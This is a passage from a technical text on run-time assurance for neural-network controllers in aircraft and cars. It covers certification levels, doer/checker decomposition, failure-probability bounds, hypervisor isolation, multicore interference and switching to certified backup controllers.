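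The conflict is less severe for smaller aircraft. For catastrophic failures in the lightest class, the FAA's guidance for small aeroplanes calls for only level C software and a probability of no more than one in a million per flight hour. A two-level drop from C would reach level E, which has no objectives. Vukas's autopilot is therefore easier to justify in a light single-engine aeroplane than in an airliner.

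Light aircraft may also warrant a less strict requirement. Hook and colleagues report over 550 deaths a year in US general aviation between 2001 and 2010, and attribute more than 40% of fatal accidents to loss of control. They cite a joint government and industry committee's estimate that autopilots could halve loss-of-control accidents at night and in poor visibility. If the level C requirement keeps cheap autopilots out of these aircraft, it may cause more deaths than it prevents. This argument is stronger for a simple wing-leveller with an affordable certified monitor than for a learning controller whose monitor nobody has yet specified.

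Some designs that look redundant do not justify a lower assurance level. Fenn and colleagues discuss a proposed collision-avoidance system for drones in which neural networks handle most situations and a conventional lookup table handles those where the networks perform poorly. The networks save memory and power, but each channel is the only source of an answer in its region, so an error in either goes uncorrected. Both channels and the part that chooses between them therefore need the full level.

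### Decomposition in cars

ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, rates hazards with an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). The levels run from A to D, with D the most demanding, which is the reverse of aviation's order. The rating depends on how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could occur, and how easily the driver could prevent it. QM, for "quality management", ranks below ASIL A and means that normal development quality is enough.

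Under the standard, a designer can split one safety requirement between two redundant elements, which is called decomposition. An ASIL D requirement can become ASIL D(D) for one element and QM(D) for the other. The letter in brackets records the original rating, so that people can later see that the QM element is connected to an ASIL D hazard. The designer can also choose C(D) with A(D), or B(D) with B(D).

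Suppose a lane-keeping system has an ASIL D requirement never to steer the car into oncoming traffic. A neural network, rated QM(D), chooses the steering angle. A simple checker, rated D(D), blocks any angle that would take the car over the centre line. Each element must be able to satisfy the original requirement by itself, and in this split the checker must do so at ASIL D. The safety argument then does not depend on the network. The designer still has to integrate and test the combination at ASIL D, and decomposition does not relax the limits on random hardware failures.

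Self-driving car engineers call this arrangement a doer/checker pair. The doer plans a path, and the checker tests whether it is safe. If the checker can only reject paths, a rejection leaves the car without a command, which is acceptable if the car can brake safely to a stop. On a motorway, stopping in the lane might cause a crash, so the car needs a second, simpler doer that can bring it to the hard shoulder. An aeroplane can't stop in flight, so aviation designs nearly always include a backup controller.

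The two industries differ mainly in how much they require of the untrusted component. Under D(D) and QM(D), the doer needs no safety evidence of its own. Aviation still requires the component to meet level C, even though a level A monitor checks it. This gives some protection if the monitor has a gap, but it excludes components for which developers can't produce level C evidence. Aviation levels don't convert to ASILs, because an aviation level prescribes how rigorously people must work, while an ASIL also sets numerical targets for hardware.

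### What independence means, and how a common cause defeats it

Both industries allow the lower level only if the parts are sufficiently independent. ISO 26262 distinguishes two ways independence can fail. In a cascading failure, one element's fault spreads to the other, as when the network overwrites the checker's memory. The standard calls the absence of cascading failures "freedom from interference". In a common-cause failure, a single event disables both elements without either affecting the other. Independence requires the absence of both kinds of failure, and the designer has to carry out a dependent-failure analysis to look for them.

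ARP4754A, the 2010 revision, distinguishes functional independence from item development independence. Functional independence means that the parts perform different functions based on different requirements, so one mistaken requirement is less likely to affect both. Item development independence means that the parts were developed differently, for example in different programming languages or by different design teams. F3269-21 recommends partitioning and modularity, but its general requirements set no criterion for independence between the complex function and its monitor.

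Isolation deals with cascading failures but does little to prevent failures with a common cause. Suppose the network and the monitor use the same altimeter, and it reads 500 feet too high. The network could fly the aeroplane into a hill without the monitor intervening, because the measured height would still be within the monitor's limits. This could happen even with both programs working as designed on separate processors, and developing the monitor to level A would not prevent it.

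An error in a shared requirement can do the same damage. If the flight-test department supplied the wrong stalling speed for an iced-up wing, the developers of the network and of the backup controller may both have used it. Fenn and colleagues point out a version of this problem specific to learned components. The network's developers discover while training and testing it where it performs badly, and therefore where the monitor should switch to the backup. They do that work at the network's lower level of rigour, but the result becomes part of the specification of a level A monitor, which can be no more trustworthy than the data used to set its threshold.

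A network usually receives processed images. Fenn and colleagues note that if the monitor uses the same images for convenience, the processing code has to meet the monitor's level. The builder has to either certify that code to level A or give the monitor its own path from the raw data.

Duplicating the network doesn't provide independence either. In Paul and colleagues' runway system, each camera has its own perception unit, and the flight management system compares the three results and announces a failure if all three disagree for ten consecutive cycles. This may catch a blinded camera or an isolated mistake. But if all three units run the same network, they may make the same mistake, which the comparison would not detect. The network they studied had been trained on images from all lighting conditions, yet its squared error was 15.7 on night images and between 2.7 and 3.7 on the others.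 At night, all three units would be at their least accurate. This design also leaves the networks at level A, since no simpler part could work out the aircraft's position by itself.

### Updating the network after certification

The second edition of F3269 specifically allows upgrades after certification, and these upgrades make run-time assurance attractive to manufacturers. A team could retrain the autopilot every month without changing the monitor.

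The benefit depends on the new version fitting the existing safety case. The new network must send the same kinds of command through the same interface and stay within the processing time and memory reserved for it. It must also be used only in the conditions already covered, even if retraining lets it land in stronger crosswinds.

If a builder obtained a higher trigger threshold by promising that the network never commands a roll faster than 10 degrees per second, the builder must prove this again for each release. The builder must also rejustify a threshold derived from a map of the old network's weak spots, because retraining may move those spots.

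The level C requirement reduces the benefit further, because a regulator who insists on it will require new level C evidence for each new network, even if the monitor hasn't changed. Monthly updates are therefore practical mainly where the regulator accepts a component with no level of its own, as with a QM(D) doer in a car.

An update can also change how often the assured parts have to act. Under F3269-21, the designer should specify an acceptable false-alarm rate and prevent frequent switching back and forth. A new network that flies the aircraft closer to the trigger threshold might cause too many false alarms and too much switching without breaking any safety bound.

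### How reliable the rescue has to be

Suppose the learning controller gets into a situation from which it needs rescue once in 1,000 flight hours, and the target is at most one catastrophe in a billion hours. If *r* is the rate at which the controller needs rescue and *q* is the probability that a needed rescue fails, then

catastrophes per hour = *r* × *q*.

With *r* = 10⁻³ and a target of 10⁻⁹, *q* can be at most 10⁻⁶, so the monitor, switch and backup controller together can fail in no more than one rescue in a million.

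| How often the controller needs rescue | Permitted rescue failures, target 10⁻⁹ per hour | Permitted rescue failures, target 10⁻⁶ per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 hours | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Once in 1,000 hours | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Once in 100,000 hours | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 |
| No credit for the controller | Assured parts carry the whole 10⁻⁹ per hour | Assured parts carry the whole 10⁻⁶ per hour |

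The last row uses the worst-case assumption, so the aircraft needs the assured parts continuously, and their probability of failure per hour must itself be below the target. To use one of the easier rows, a builder has to show how often the assured parts must step in for the controller. Paul and colleagues list the failure probabilities of learned components among the open questions, so the row without credit is the safest one to design for at present.

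Even the one-in-a-million figure is hard to demonstrate, because 95% confidence requires about three million rescues without a failure. At one rescue per 1,000 hours of service, that would take three billion hours, which is no quicker than testing the complete aircraft. A simulator can start each test at the moment of danger, so at ten seconds per rescue, a single simulator running in real time would finish in just under a year. The reliability of the result depends on how closely the simulated situations match the dangerous ones the controller actually gets into.

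Hardware faults also use up part of the allowance. Suppose the monitor's processor fails silently once in a million hours, and the crew tests it before each ten-hour flight. The probability that it has already failed when needed then averages about five in a million, five times the whole allowance. This is one reason F3269-21 requires the designer to detect and handle failures of the assured components themselves.

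#### Why the two probabilities can't simply be multiplied

In the formula, *q* is the probability that the rescue fails *when the controller needs it*. A builder might instead measure how often the monitor fails across all flight conditions and multiply that by the controller's failure rate. This is correct only if the two fail independently, and there is good reason to doubt that they do. In Rushby, in *Architecture, Arguments, and Confidence*, a set of slides on redundant systems, the probability that two software channels both fail is

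pfd_A × pfd_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Here pfd is a channel's average probability of failure on demand, and θ is its probability of failing on a particular demand. A demand is an occasion when the system must act. The covariance is positive if demands that are hard for one channel tend to be hard for the other. Rushby notes that the same considerations apply to an operational system and its monitor.

Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose one situation in 100 is hard, perhaps because ice is forming on both the wings and the sensors. The controller fails in 10% of hard situations and 0.1% of easy ones, and the monitor fails in 5% of hard situations and 0.001% of easy ones. Multiplying their average failure rates, about 0.2% and 0.05%, gives one double failure in a million situations. The true figure is about 50 in a million, because nearly all the double failures occur in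 hard situations.

Builders sometimes hope to cover this by multiplying pessimistic figures for the two channels. Littlewood and Povyakalo, in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, describe this as an informal approach that relies on the figures being pessimistic enough. In the icing example, the builder would have had to overstate each average about sevenfold, and could not have learned this from the averages alone.

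#### A monitor that might be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, showed how to multiply two probabilities without assuming that the channels fail independently. Channel A is conventionally engineered and presumably contains faults, so one can claim only a certain reliability for it. Channel B is so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may contain no relevant faults. In a run-time assured system, A would be the learning controller and B the assured components together.

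Rushby's *On the reliability of Monitored Systems* defines "perfect" software as software that will never fail with respect to the critical claims in the safety case, however long it operates. It may still have other faults, such as a misspelt message on its maintenance screen.

The argument starts from a system that is safe whenever either channel works. Let *p*_A be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and let *p*_B be the probability that B is imperfect. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect, since a perfect B would save it. Littlewood and Rushby then assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails every time A does. This gives

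probability of system failure ≤ *p*_A × *p*_B.

*p*_A and *p*_B can be multiplied because *p*_B is the probability that B contains a relevant fault, not the probability that B fails on a particular demand. Whether B has such a fault is settled before the flight begins. Once *p*_A is known, learning that B has a fault gives no further information about whether A will fail on the next demand. The icing example is no longer a problem, because the bound already assumes that a faulty monitor fails in the ice.

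For the controller that needs rescue once in 1,000 hours, the builder would have to be 99.9999% sure that the assured software is perfect to meet the airliner target. That is a very strong claim for a monitor, a switch and a backup controller together. A one-in-1,000 chance that the software is imperfect seems more realistic if it is small and carefully verified, and the bound is then one catastrophe in a million hours. That rate is a thousand times too high for an airliner but meets the target for the lightest class of aeroplane.

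The bound of one in a million hours also differs from an ordinary failure rate because it averages two cases, weighted by how strongly the assessor believes in each. If the monitor is perfect, this kind of catastrophe never happens. If it has a fault, every aircraft of the type has the same fault, and the fleet could suffer up to one catastrophe per 1,000 hours until someone finds it.

Independence comes back at this point, in the assessor's beliefs. Nobody knows *p*_A and *p*_B exactly, and the same doubts may affect both estimates. An assessor who suspects that the hazard analysis missed something should think less of the controller and of the monitor. Littlewood and Rushby handle this by setting aside a probability *C* for some shared misunderstanding and assuming that both channels then fail for certain. If the remaining doubts are independent, the bound becomes at most

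*C* + *P*_A × *P*_B,

where *P*_A and *P*_B are the assessor's average estimates in the remaining cases. However good the two channels are, the bound can't fall below *C*. A wrong stalling speed in the requirements belongs in this term, and no amount of checking the monitor's code against those requirements would reduce it.

In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later tried to make the method easier to use. They accept the simple product as a conservative bound but stress that the dependence between an assessor's beliefs remains. They replace perfection with "quasi-perfection", a failure probability so small that it makes no practical difference over the life of a fleet. This is easier to believe than complete freedom from faults.

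Littlewood and Rushby also extended their analysis to monitors that act when they shouldn't. A false activation can happen without the controller failing, so the controller's good record doesn't reduce this risk. If the takeover is dangerous, such as a sudden pull-up close to another aircraft, the builder has to add that danger to the system's total risk.

### When training makes the monitor less effective

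Training the controller reduces *r* but may also raise *q*, so *r* × *q* may not fall and the aircraft may be no safer. A monitor with gaps catches some kinds of error more easily than others. If training mainly removes the errors that the monitor would have caught, the remaining errors will be harder to catch.

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, looked for this effect in simulated driving. A learned controller drove the car, while a separate safety monitor watched for hazards and triggered emergency action to avoid accidents. They found that further training of the controller could make the monitor less effective, and that a round of training could even make the car as a whole less safe while making the controller's own driving safer. They present the work as an initial exploration, and one simulated architecture can't show how common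 the effect is. It does refute the assumption that a monitor necessarily gives the same protection as long as it isn't changed.

An invented example shows how both results can occur. Suppose the original controller makes 100 dangerous errors over some distance and the monitor catches 95, leaving five accidents. After training, the controller makes only 20 over the same distance. If the monitor catches 16 of them, its success rate has fallen from 95% to 80%, but the car is safer because there are only four accidents. If it catches only 12, there are eight accidents, more than before training, even though the controller makes far fewer dangerous errors. This could happen if training makes the controller drive faster, which leaves the monitor less time to react.

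The effect requires a monitor that misses something. If the assured components can keep the aircraft recoverable after any command, training cannot produce a command that defeats them. But their guarantee depends on assumptions about the sensors, the weather and the aircraft model, and a retrained controller may spend more time in conditions where one of those assumptions is weak. For example, an autopilot that learns to save fuel by flying through the edges of storms would meet winds near or above the assumed limits far more often than its predecessor did.

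A builder who can't prove that the monitor is complete therefore has to evaluate it again with each new controller. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three measures suited to this: how much danger the monitor removes, how much remains with the monitor in place, and how much useful operation it prevents. The remaining danger is the measure to compare between controller versions, since the monitor's success rate can fall while the system gets safer.

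In the airliner example, this evaluation would repeat the three million simulated rescues, starting from the situations that the new controller gets into. The certified code would stay the same, but updating the controller monthly would keep about a dozen simulators running continuously. A controller that keeps learning in flight has no finished version to test in the simulators.

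## Isolating the component's software and timing

The worst-case assumption covers every command the network could send, but not any other way the network could affect the aircraft. If the network runs on the same computer as the level A monitor, the builder has to ensure that the network can affect the aircraft only through its commands.

### Harm without a bad command

Suppose a fault in the network's software makes it write past the end of an array, and the monitor's settings come next in memory. The write could change the bank threshold from 45 degrees to 4,500. The monitor would keep running its certified code but would never intervene.

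The network could also get stuck in a loop and use up the processor time that the monitor needs. Even on separate processors, the two may share a data bus, and a network that floods it with messages can delay the backup controller's command to the control surfaces. *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) reports that accelerators such as graphics processors shorten the average time a network takes but make the delay much more variable, especially when several networks compete for the same accelerator. A network that only labels landmarks on a map display could therefore delay the one that flies the aircraft.

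The network may also produce its command late. If the control surfaces hold their last commanded position, that position may be wrong a moment later in a steep turn.

Much of the danger comes from the software around the network. Developers usually run networks with frameworks such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, on a full operating system such as Linux. These are large and depend on many outside libraries, and Nesti and colleagues note that the frameworks' developers did not follow safety or security practices. These weaknesses also make them targets for attack. De Niz, Andersson and colleagues point out in *Mixed-Trust Computing for Real-Time Systems* that a bug can accidentally overwrite memory or delay a command, so bugs and attacks call for much the same defences.

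### Partitions, separate computers and hypervisors

Memory partitioning deals with the overwritten threshold. The processor checks each memory access against a table of addresses the running program may use, and blocks any other access. On an ordinary computer, an operating system such as Linux maintains this table, so a fault in the operating system could still let the learning component access the monitor's memory. The designer also has to restrict devices that write to memory directly, such as network cards.

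Time partitioning protects against the endless loop. In each 20-millisecond cycle, the monitor and backup controller might get the first 5 milliseconds and the network the other 15. A hardware timer stops the network at the end of its slot whether or not it has finished, so a network stuck in a loop uses up only its own 15 milliseconds.

A builder can avoid most of the sharing by giving the network its own computer, connected to the assured components only by a link that carries data and commands. Nesti and colleagues object that this duplicates hardware, which may exceed the space, weight or power limits of small robots and drones. Separation also adds communication. Clark and colleagues warn that a monitor in its own partition needs its observations forwarded across the boundary, which puts extra load on the system bus that the designer must account for. The added delay also affects where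 the designer can set the trigger threshold.

A hypervisor is a small program that runs directly on the hardware, beneath the operating systems, and divides a single computer into separate virtual machines. The network and its copy of Linux run in one of them. Linux still maintains its own memory table, but every address then passes through a second table that only the hypervisor can change. Even an intruder with full control of Linux therefore can't reach the monitor's memory.

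The hypervisor must be trustworthy too. Under the FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024), software that separates partitions must be assured to at least the highest level of any software it separates, so a hypervisor that protects a level A monitor is also level A. De Niz and colleagues consider today's operating systems too complex to verify, but developers have mathematically verified much smaller programs, including the seL4 microkernel and the uberXMHF micro-hypervisor.

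### Mixed-trust computing

Complete isolation would protect the monitor but would also stop the network from flying the aircraft. De Niz and colleagues call that arrangement "disjoint-trust computing", in which verified software does everything critical and untrusted software only runs beside it. In their alternative, mixed-trust computing, the network may compute a critical command, subject to two small trusted programs. The logical enforcer checks the command, and the temporal enforcer acts if no approved command has arrived by a set time.

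In the symbols used earlier, *F* gives the aircraft's next state and *W* is the set of disturbances. Let *K* be the largest set of safe states in which the system can be kept indefinitely, so that every state in *K* has at least one command that leads back into *K* whatever the disturbance. In state *x*, the acceptable commands are

*A*(*x*) = {*u* : *F*(*x*, *u*, *w*) ∈ *K* for every *w* in *W*}.

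If the network's command is in *A*(*x*), the logical enforcer passes it on. Otherwise it substitutes a command that is. The temporal enforcer has a single default command *d*, which the designer chooses in advance so that

*d* ∈ *A*(*x*) for every *x* in *K*.

Because *d* is acceptable in every state in *K*, the temporal enforcer doesn't need the current state as an input, and its code can be very short.

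This condition is hard to meet. De Niz and colleagues use a drone that hovers by default, and *K* still has to exclude states in which the drone is flying towards a fence too fast to stop. An aeroplane can't hover, and no fixed position of its control surfaces is safe in every state, since the aileron setting that levels a left bank makes a right bank steeper. Its temporal enforcer would so have to release a command that the backup controller had already computed from the current state. F3269-21 makes this possible by requiring the backup controller to have a usable output ready.

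The two enforcers need different protection. The logical enforcer has to wait for the network's command, so the network can always delay it. It runs in the network's virtual machine, and the hypervisor can only guard the memory that holds its code and data against changes. The temporal enforcer does not depend on the network. It runs inside the hypervisor with its own hardware timer, which software in the virtual machine cannot reprogram. The hypervisor takes control first when the computer powers on, so the temporal enforcer works even if Linux never starts.

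### A cycle in which the controller is late

The designer sets the temporal enforcer's timer to

*E* = *D* − *R*,

where *D* is the deadline for the cycle's command and *R* is the longest time the temporal enforcer could need, including any wait for other trusted tasks. In the drone application, a mission computer sends a velocity command every 50 milliseconds. If *R* were 5 milliseconds, *E* would be 45. With a learning controller on the mission computer, a late cycle might go like this:

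- **0 ms:** The controller reads the drone's position and starts computing. The hypervisor's timer starts.
- **20 ms:** The controller would normally have finished by now. The logical enforcer would have checked the command, and a single call would have sent it and cancelled the timer. This time the controller is still computing.
- **45 ms:** The timer expires. The hypervisor interrupts the virtual machine, and the temporal enforcer sends the hover command.
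- **50 ms:** The next cycle begins, and the timer starts again.
- **58 ms:** The controller finishes its old command. A small protected check in the Linux kernel discards it.
- **95 ms:** If no fresh command has arrived, the temporal enforcer sends the hover command again.

The old command must be discarded because the controller computed it from the drone's position at 0 milliseconds. The drone has since started to hover, and a velocity that was safe from the old position and speed might now take it through a fence.

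De Niz and colleagues prove that five conditions are necessary and sufficient for their safety model to hold against an intruder who can change or delay the untrusted software. Together, the conditions require exactly one command per cycle, issued by one of the two enforcers. A command from the logical enforcer must come from a computation that began and ended in the same cycle, and the temporal enforcer must start on time and finish before the cycle ends. The proof assumes that the enforcers' own code is correct.

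They built the system on a Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap single-board computer, and deliberately crashed the Linux kernel while two tasks were running. The default actions continued on schedule. The faster task had a period of one second, with its normal computation at the start of each period and its default action at the end, so the first default action was recorded 1.98 seconds after the last normal computation had begun. Every period had its output, but the calculation of *K* has to allow for a command that stays in force for almost two periods, which a designer could easily overlook.

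The drone test used real mission and flight computers connected to a simulated aircraft, and covered both temporary and permanent failures. The enforcers prevented the drone from failing in both cases. The untrusted software was a route-following program, so the test provides little evidence about how often a neural network would be late. The default action, a hover, relied on a separate flight computer running the open-source PX4 autopilot.

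Under this scheme, stopping an overrunning task took 26 microseconds on average and 43 at most, which is negligible in a 50-millisecond cycle. Reserving time for default actions that rarely happen takes up more of the processor's capacity. De Niz and colleagues generated random sets of ten tasks, with a tenth of each task's maximum computing time reserved for its trusted part. The share of sets for which they could guarantee every deadline began to fall once the tasks used just over 20% of the processor.

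A single default action may also be too crude for a system that could keep running with reduced functions. De Niz's *Mixed-Trust Real-Time Computation* describes an extension that adds degraded modes and reserves time for switching between modes.

### Two domains on one chip

Nesti and colleagues described a similar separation for neural networks in a September 2025 preprint, which appeared in a journal in 2026. They use a hypervisor called CLARE to divide a chip into a "rich" domain, where the network runs under Linux, and a "safe" domain, which contains the monitor and backup controller. Three of the seven authors hold shares in Accelerat, the company that makes CLARE.

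They built two systems, both on AMD Zynq UltraScale+ chips. One balances a pendulum upright on the end of a rotating arm. The other drives a small rover along a corridor, using a laser scanner (lidar) to measure its distance from walls and obstacles.

| | Pendulum | Rover |
|---|---|---|
| Rich domain | Linux, three cores | Ubuntu Linux, two cores |
| Safe domain | Erika3 real-time system, one core | Minimal Ubuntu Linux, two cores |
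| Control period | 4 ms | 100 ms |
| Measured times | 0.289 to 3.976 ms from request to network output | Over 99% of message round trips within 0.01 ms |

In the pendulum system, the rich domain has no direct access to the sensors or motor. The safe domain reads the sensors, sends the state to the network, and collects the network's output from a port that holds only the newest message. Every 2 milliseconds, the monitor checks the pendulum's state and looks for a fresh output in the port. If the pendulum is close to falling or the output is late, the monitor switches to the backup controller. When the experimenters pushed the pendulum hard enough to destabilise it under the network's control, the backup controller took over, steadied it and returned control to the network.

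The slowest of 10,000 exchanges took 3.976 milliseconds, leaving only 24 microseconds of the 4-millisecond period. The fastest took less than a tenth as long, and none of the timed steps within the safe domain took more than 4 microseconds. At 250 cycles a second, 10,000 cycles cover only 40 seconds of operation. Even if each cycle were independent, a sample that small with no missed deadlines could not rule out a miss about every 13 seconds. The monitor's freshness check is therefore essential.

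The rover had much more time to spare, because its lidar delivered data only ten times a second. Its safe domain is less convincing, because it ran Linux and ROS 2, a set of robotics software that Nesti and colleagues say sometimes behaved unexpectedly. The hypervisor isolated the safe domain from the rich one, but a builder would struggle to certify so much software at a high level. The experimenters also had to assign each Ethernet and USB port to one domain, which complicated the design and testing.

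Both networks were small enough to run on ordinary processor cores. The measurements therefore don't cover a large vision network on an accelerator, where timing is likely to vary more.

### Why a core of its own isn't enough

A modern chip has several cores that can run programs at the same time. Giving the monitor its own core stops the network from using the monitor's processor time, but the cores usually still share the main memory and the connections to it, and often a cache (a small, fast store for recently used data).

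Suppose the monitor needs 2 milliseconds when it runs alone, half of it for calculation and half for 10,000 memory accesses of 100 nanoseconds each. A network running on three neighbouring cores is reading millions of weights. If each of the monitor's accesses waits behind three others, it takes 400 nanoseconds, and the monitor needs 5 milliseconds. The network may also push the monitor's data out of the shared cache, which adds further memory accesses. The memory partition does not block this traffic, because the network is reading only its own memory.

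De Niz and colleagues ran their mixed-trust experiments with only one active core, which avoided this problem, and their timing analysis assumes a single processor. CLARE addresses it by dividing the cache between domains and reserving memory bandwidth for each. Nesti and colleagues do not report a test in which the rich domain deliberately flooded the memory, so their timings don't show how well these defences work under the worst load.

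The FAA's guidance on multicore processors dates from January 2024 and is listed by the FAA as active. EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022) is nearly identical. Both apply when a chip has at least two active cores and any of its software is at level A, B or C. A level A monitor therefore brings the whole chip under the guidance, even if the network has no level. The FAA then expects the builder to:

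- identify every channel through which programs on different cores could interfere, and verify the defence against each;
- allocate the shared resources, and verify that total demand stays within them in the worst case;
- verify that all the software works and finishes on time with everything running in its final configuration;
- test the exchanges of data and control between programs; and
- detect and contain failures of the chip, if necessary with a "safety net" outside it.

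At level C, the builder can omit the resource check and the failure handling, and can skip the interference analysis if the safety case doesn't depend on robust partitioning.

Robust time partitioning means that no program exceeds its allotted time on its core, whether the other cores are idle or busy. A builder who has verified this, along with the equivalent protection for memory and other resources, may test each program and measure its worst-case running time separately. Without that verification, the builder must run all the other software while testing any program open to interference. Verified partitioning could therefore let a manufacturer who wants to retrain the network every month avoid repeating the monitor's timing tests after each update.

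The guidance doesn't fit learned components well. It requires all software on the chip to meet the applicable software guidance, so a network without certification evidence would probably need the same kind of exception as under ARP4754. It also assumes that programs stay on the cores assigned to them at start-up, whereas Linux normally moves tasks between the cores it controls. Its objectives exempt some co-processors and graphics processors that work under another core's control, on the grounds that they don't cause interference. That exemption would be hard to justify for an accelerator that shares memory with the monitor.

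Worst-case interference is hard to verify because a test measures only the interference from the programs chosen for it. *A Per-Access Upper Bound for Shared-Resource Interference in Direct-Mapped Multicore Architectures* (2026), a preprint, criticises existing methods for relying on such measurements or on pessimistic estimates. It instead seeks a mathematical limit on the delay and a workload that reaches that limit. Such a limit suits an untrusted component because the component's memory traffic could follow any pattern. But the result applies only to a restricted design with a fixed configuration, in which each memory address has only one possible place in the cache. Anyone using it must separately establish that the real chip meets its assumptions.

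### A harmful command that arrives on time

Even perfect isolation does not change the network's commands, so if the network outputs a command for full left roll, the partitions and timers will still deliver it on time.

Nesti and colleagues used their rover to demonstrate the problem. The network normally commanded at most 1 metre per second. To imitate an attack on the rich domain, they doubled its output, raising the maximum to 2. The hypervisor did not intervene, because the network was still using its own memory and sending its commands through the permitted channel. At the higher speed, the rover began to weave along the straight part of the corridor, probably because the network had never trained at that speed. Whenever the rover came too close to a wall, the safe domain cut the commanded speed to 1.5 metres per second, or to 1 if it was closer still. The rover reached the end of the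 corridor without an emergency stop.

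## Switching to a certified backup controller

When a harmful command arrives on time, the monitor has to switch to the backup controller while that controller can still prevent an accident. Vehicles have momentum, so a car moving at 10 metres per second towards a wall one metre away will hit it even if it brakes. The monitor therefore has to account for which states the backup controller can still recover from, and how far the network could move the vehicle before a takeover has any effect.

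### The recoverable set and the switching condition

The safe set *S* contains every state in which no harm is happening. For the car, that means every state in which it isn't touching the wall. The recoverable set *R* is smaller, containing only the states from which the backup controller, if it took over immediately, would keep the system in *S* from then on.

In the symbols used earlier, *F* gives the next state and *W* is the set of disturbances. Let β(*x*) be the backup controller's command in state *x*. Then *R* lies inside *S*, and

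*F*(*x*, β(*x*), *w*) ∈ *R* for every *x* in *R* and every *w* in *W*.

A system that is in *R* when the backup controller takes over therefore stays in *R*. *R* depends on the backup controller. One that could steer around the wall as well as brake would have a larger *R* than one that can only brake. The set *K* in mixed-trust computing only requires that some suitable command exist in each state, so it is at least as large as *R*.

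The monitor may leave the network in control only if the state will still be recoverable when the monitor's next decision takes effect, whatever the network commands until then. Let *T* be the time until that moment. Phan, Yang and colleagues, in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, split the condition into two tests:

- every state the system could reach within *T* is safe; and
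- every state it could be in at the end of *T* is recoverable.

The second test isn't enough by itself because it checks only the end of *T*. If a drone is heading for a thin mast, the calculation might place it safely on the other side by then, even though it would hit the mast on the way.

If both tests pass, the system will still be recoverable at the next decision, when the monitor can either run the tests again or switch to a backup controller that can recover it.

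The monitor's lookahead time, *T*, is longer than the interval between decisions. *SOTER*, a programming framework for robots (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), runs the monitor once every Δ seconds. Danger may arise just after a check, so up to Δ can pass before the monitor detects it, and the backup controller may need up to another Δ to issue its first command. The monitor therefore looks 2Δ ahead. F3269-21 similarly requires designers to measure every delay from the sensor reading through detection, selection of a backup controller and switching to the end of the recovery.

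### A car in front of a wall

Suppose the car is travelling towards the wall at *v* = 10 m/s. The backup controller brakes at *b* = 5 m/s², and the network can accelerate the car at up to *a*ᵤ = 2 m/s². Braking to a stop takes *v*²/(2*b*), or 10 metres, so at this speed the recoverable set contains every position at least 10 metres from the wall.

The worst thing the network can do is accelerate for the whole of *T*. The car then travels *vT* + *a*ᵤ*T*²/2 and reaches a speed of *v* + *a*ᵤ*T* before the brakes come on. The monitor must therefore take over if the distance to the wall is less than

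*vT* + *a*ᵤ*T*²/2 + (*v* + *a*ᵤ*T*)²/(2*b*).

With a delay of 0.2 seconds, this is 2 + 0.04 + 10.82 = 12.86 metres. If the builder knew that the network never accelerates, 12 metres would be enough, so the worst-case assumption adds 0.86 metres.

| Delay *T* | Trigger distance, any command | Trigger distance, network never accelerates | Price of the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 12.86 m | 12 m | 0.86 m |
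| 0.5 s | 17.35 m | 15 m | 2.35 m |

In this example, cutting the delay from 0.5 to 0.2 seconds lowers the trigger distance more than proving that the network never accelerates. The proof alone lowers it from 17.35 to 15 metres, while the shorter delay alone lowers it to 12.86 metres and requires no evidence about the network.

The monitor can also require less distance if it checks each command before the car carries it out. If the network's command is to hold the speed for the next 0.2 seconds, and the switch forwards exactly that command, then 12 metres is enough for this cycle. The builder still doesn't need to predict what the network will do next, because the monitor relies only on the command it has checked.

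The trigger distance changes with the car's speed, so it is what ASTM calls a dynamic threshold. The standard warns that such thresholds may be imprecise and may need an extra safety margin. Errors in the model can do much more harm than imprecise arithmetic. Suppose the road is wet and the brakes achieve only 3 m/s². A car that just passes the test at 12.86 metres, and then accelerates for 0.2 seconds before braking, hits the wall at about 6.6 m/s. This is the last of ASTM's four outcomes, in which the backup controller cannot keep the system inside its bounds. The switching condition rules it out only if the assumptions about the brakes, the delay and the sensors are true.

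### Coverage with several backup controllers

In the coverage formula of F3269-21, *B*₁, *B*₂ and so on are the recoverable sets of the available backup controllers. The monitor's detection range can limit coverage further. If the car's monitor can detect a wall only up to 15 metres away, the trigger distance cannot exceed 15 metres. This limits the car to about 10.9 m/s with a 0.2-second delay and about 9.1 m/s with a 0.5-second delay. At 10 m/s, the car with the longer delay is outside its coverage, even though its brakes work.

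An example from Clark and colleagues shows why the formula takes the union of the backup controllers' sets. Two aircraft must stay at least five miles apart. The first holds its speed and heading, while the second can carry on, turn left by a fixed angle or turn right by the same angle. Clark and colleagues plot the relative positions that lead to a conflict for each manoeuvre. Some positions are safe only if the second aircraft turns left, others only if it turns right, and others with either turn. A backup controller that turns left and another that turns right therefore cover more positions together than either does alone. None of the three manoeuvres avoids a conflict from some positions, so the monitor must act before the aircraft reaches them. When several backup controllers are available, F3269-21 requires a priority scheme, for example one that picks the option with the least risky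 outcome.

A vehicle may also have several untrusted controllers, each with its own monitor and backup. F3269-21 permits this as long as they don't compete to output the same data. Phan and colleagues describe a case where meeting that condition isn't enough. Their ground rover has a mission planner that chooses destinations and a navigation controller that drives to them. When the battery runs low, the backup planner sends the rover back to the last power station it visited. The backup navigator guarantees that the return trip will use no more energy than the outward one. If a full battery holds 100 units, the planner can therefore let the rover use almost 50 before it turns back.

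The untrusted navigator offers no such guarantee and might take a longer way home. If the planner switched to its backup but the navigator did not, the rover could still run out of power, even though each monitor had worked correctly. The planner and navigator must therefore switch together. Phan and colleagues prove that, under this rule, the rover neither runs out of power nor hits a stationary obstacle.

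### How designers find the recoverable set

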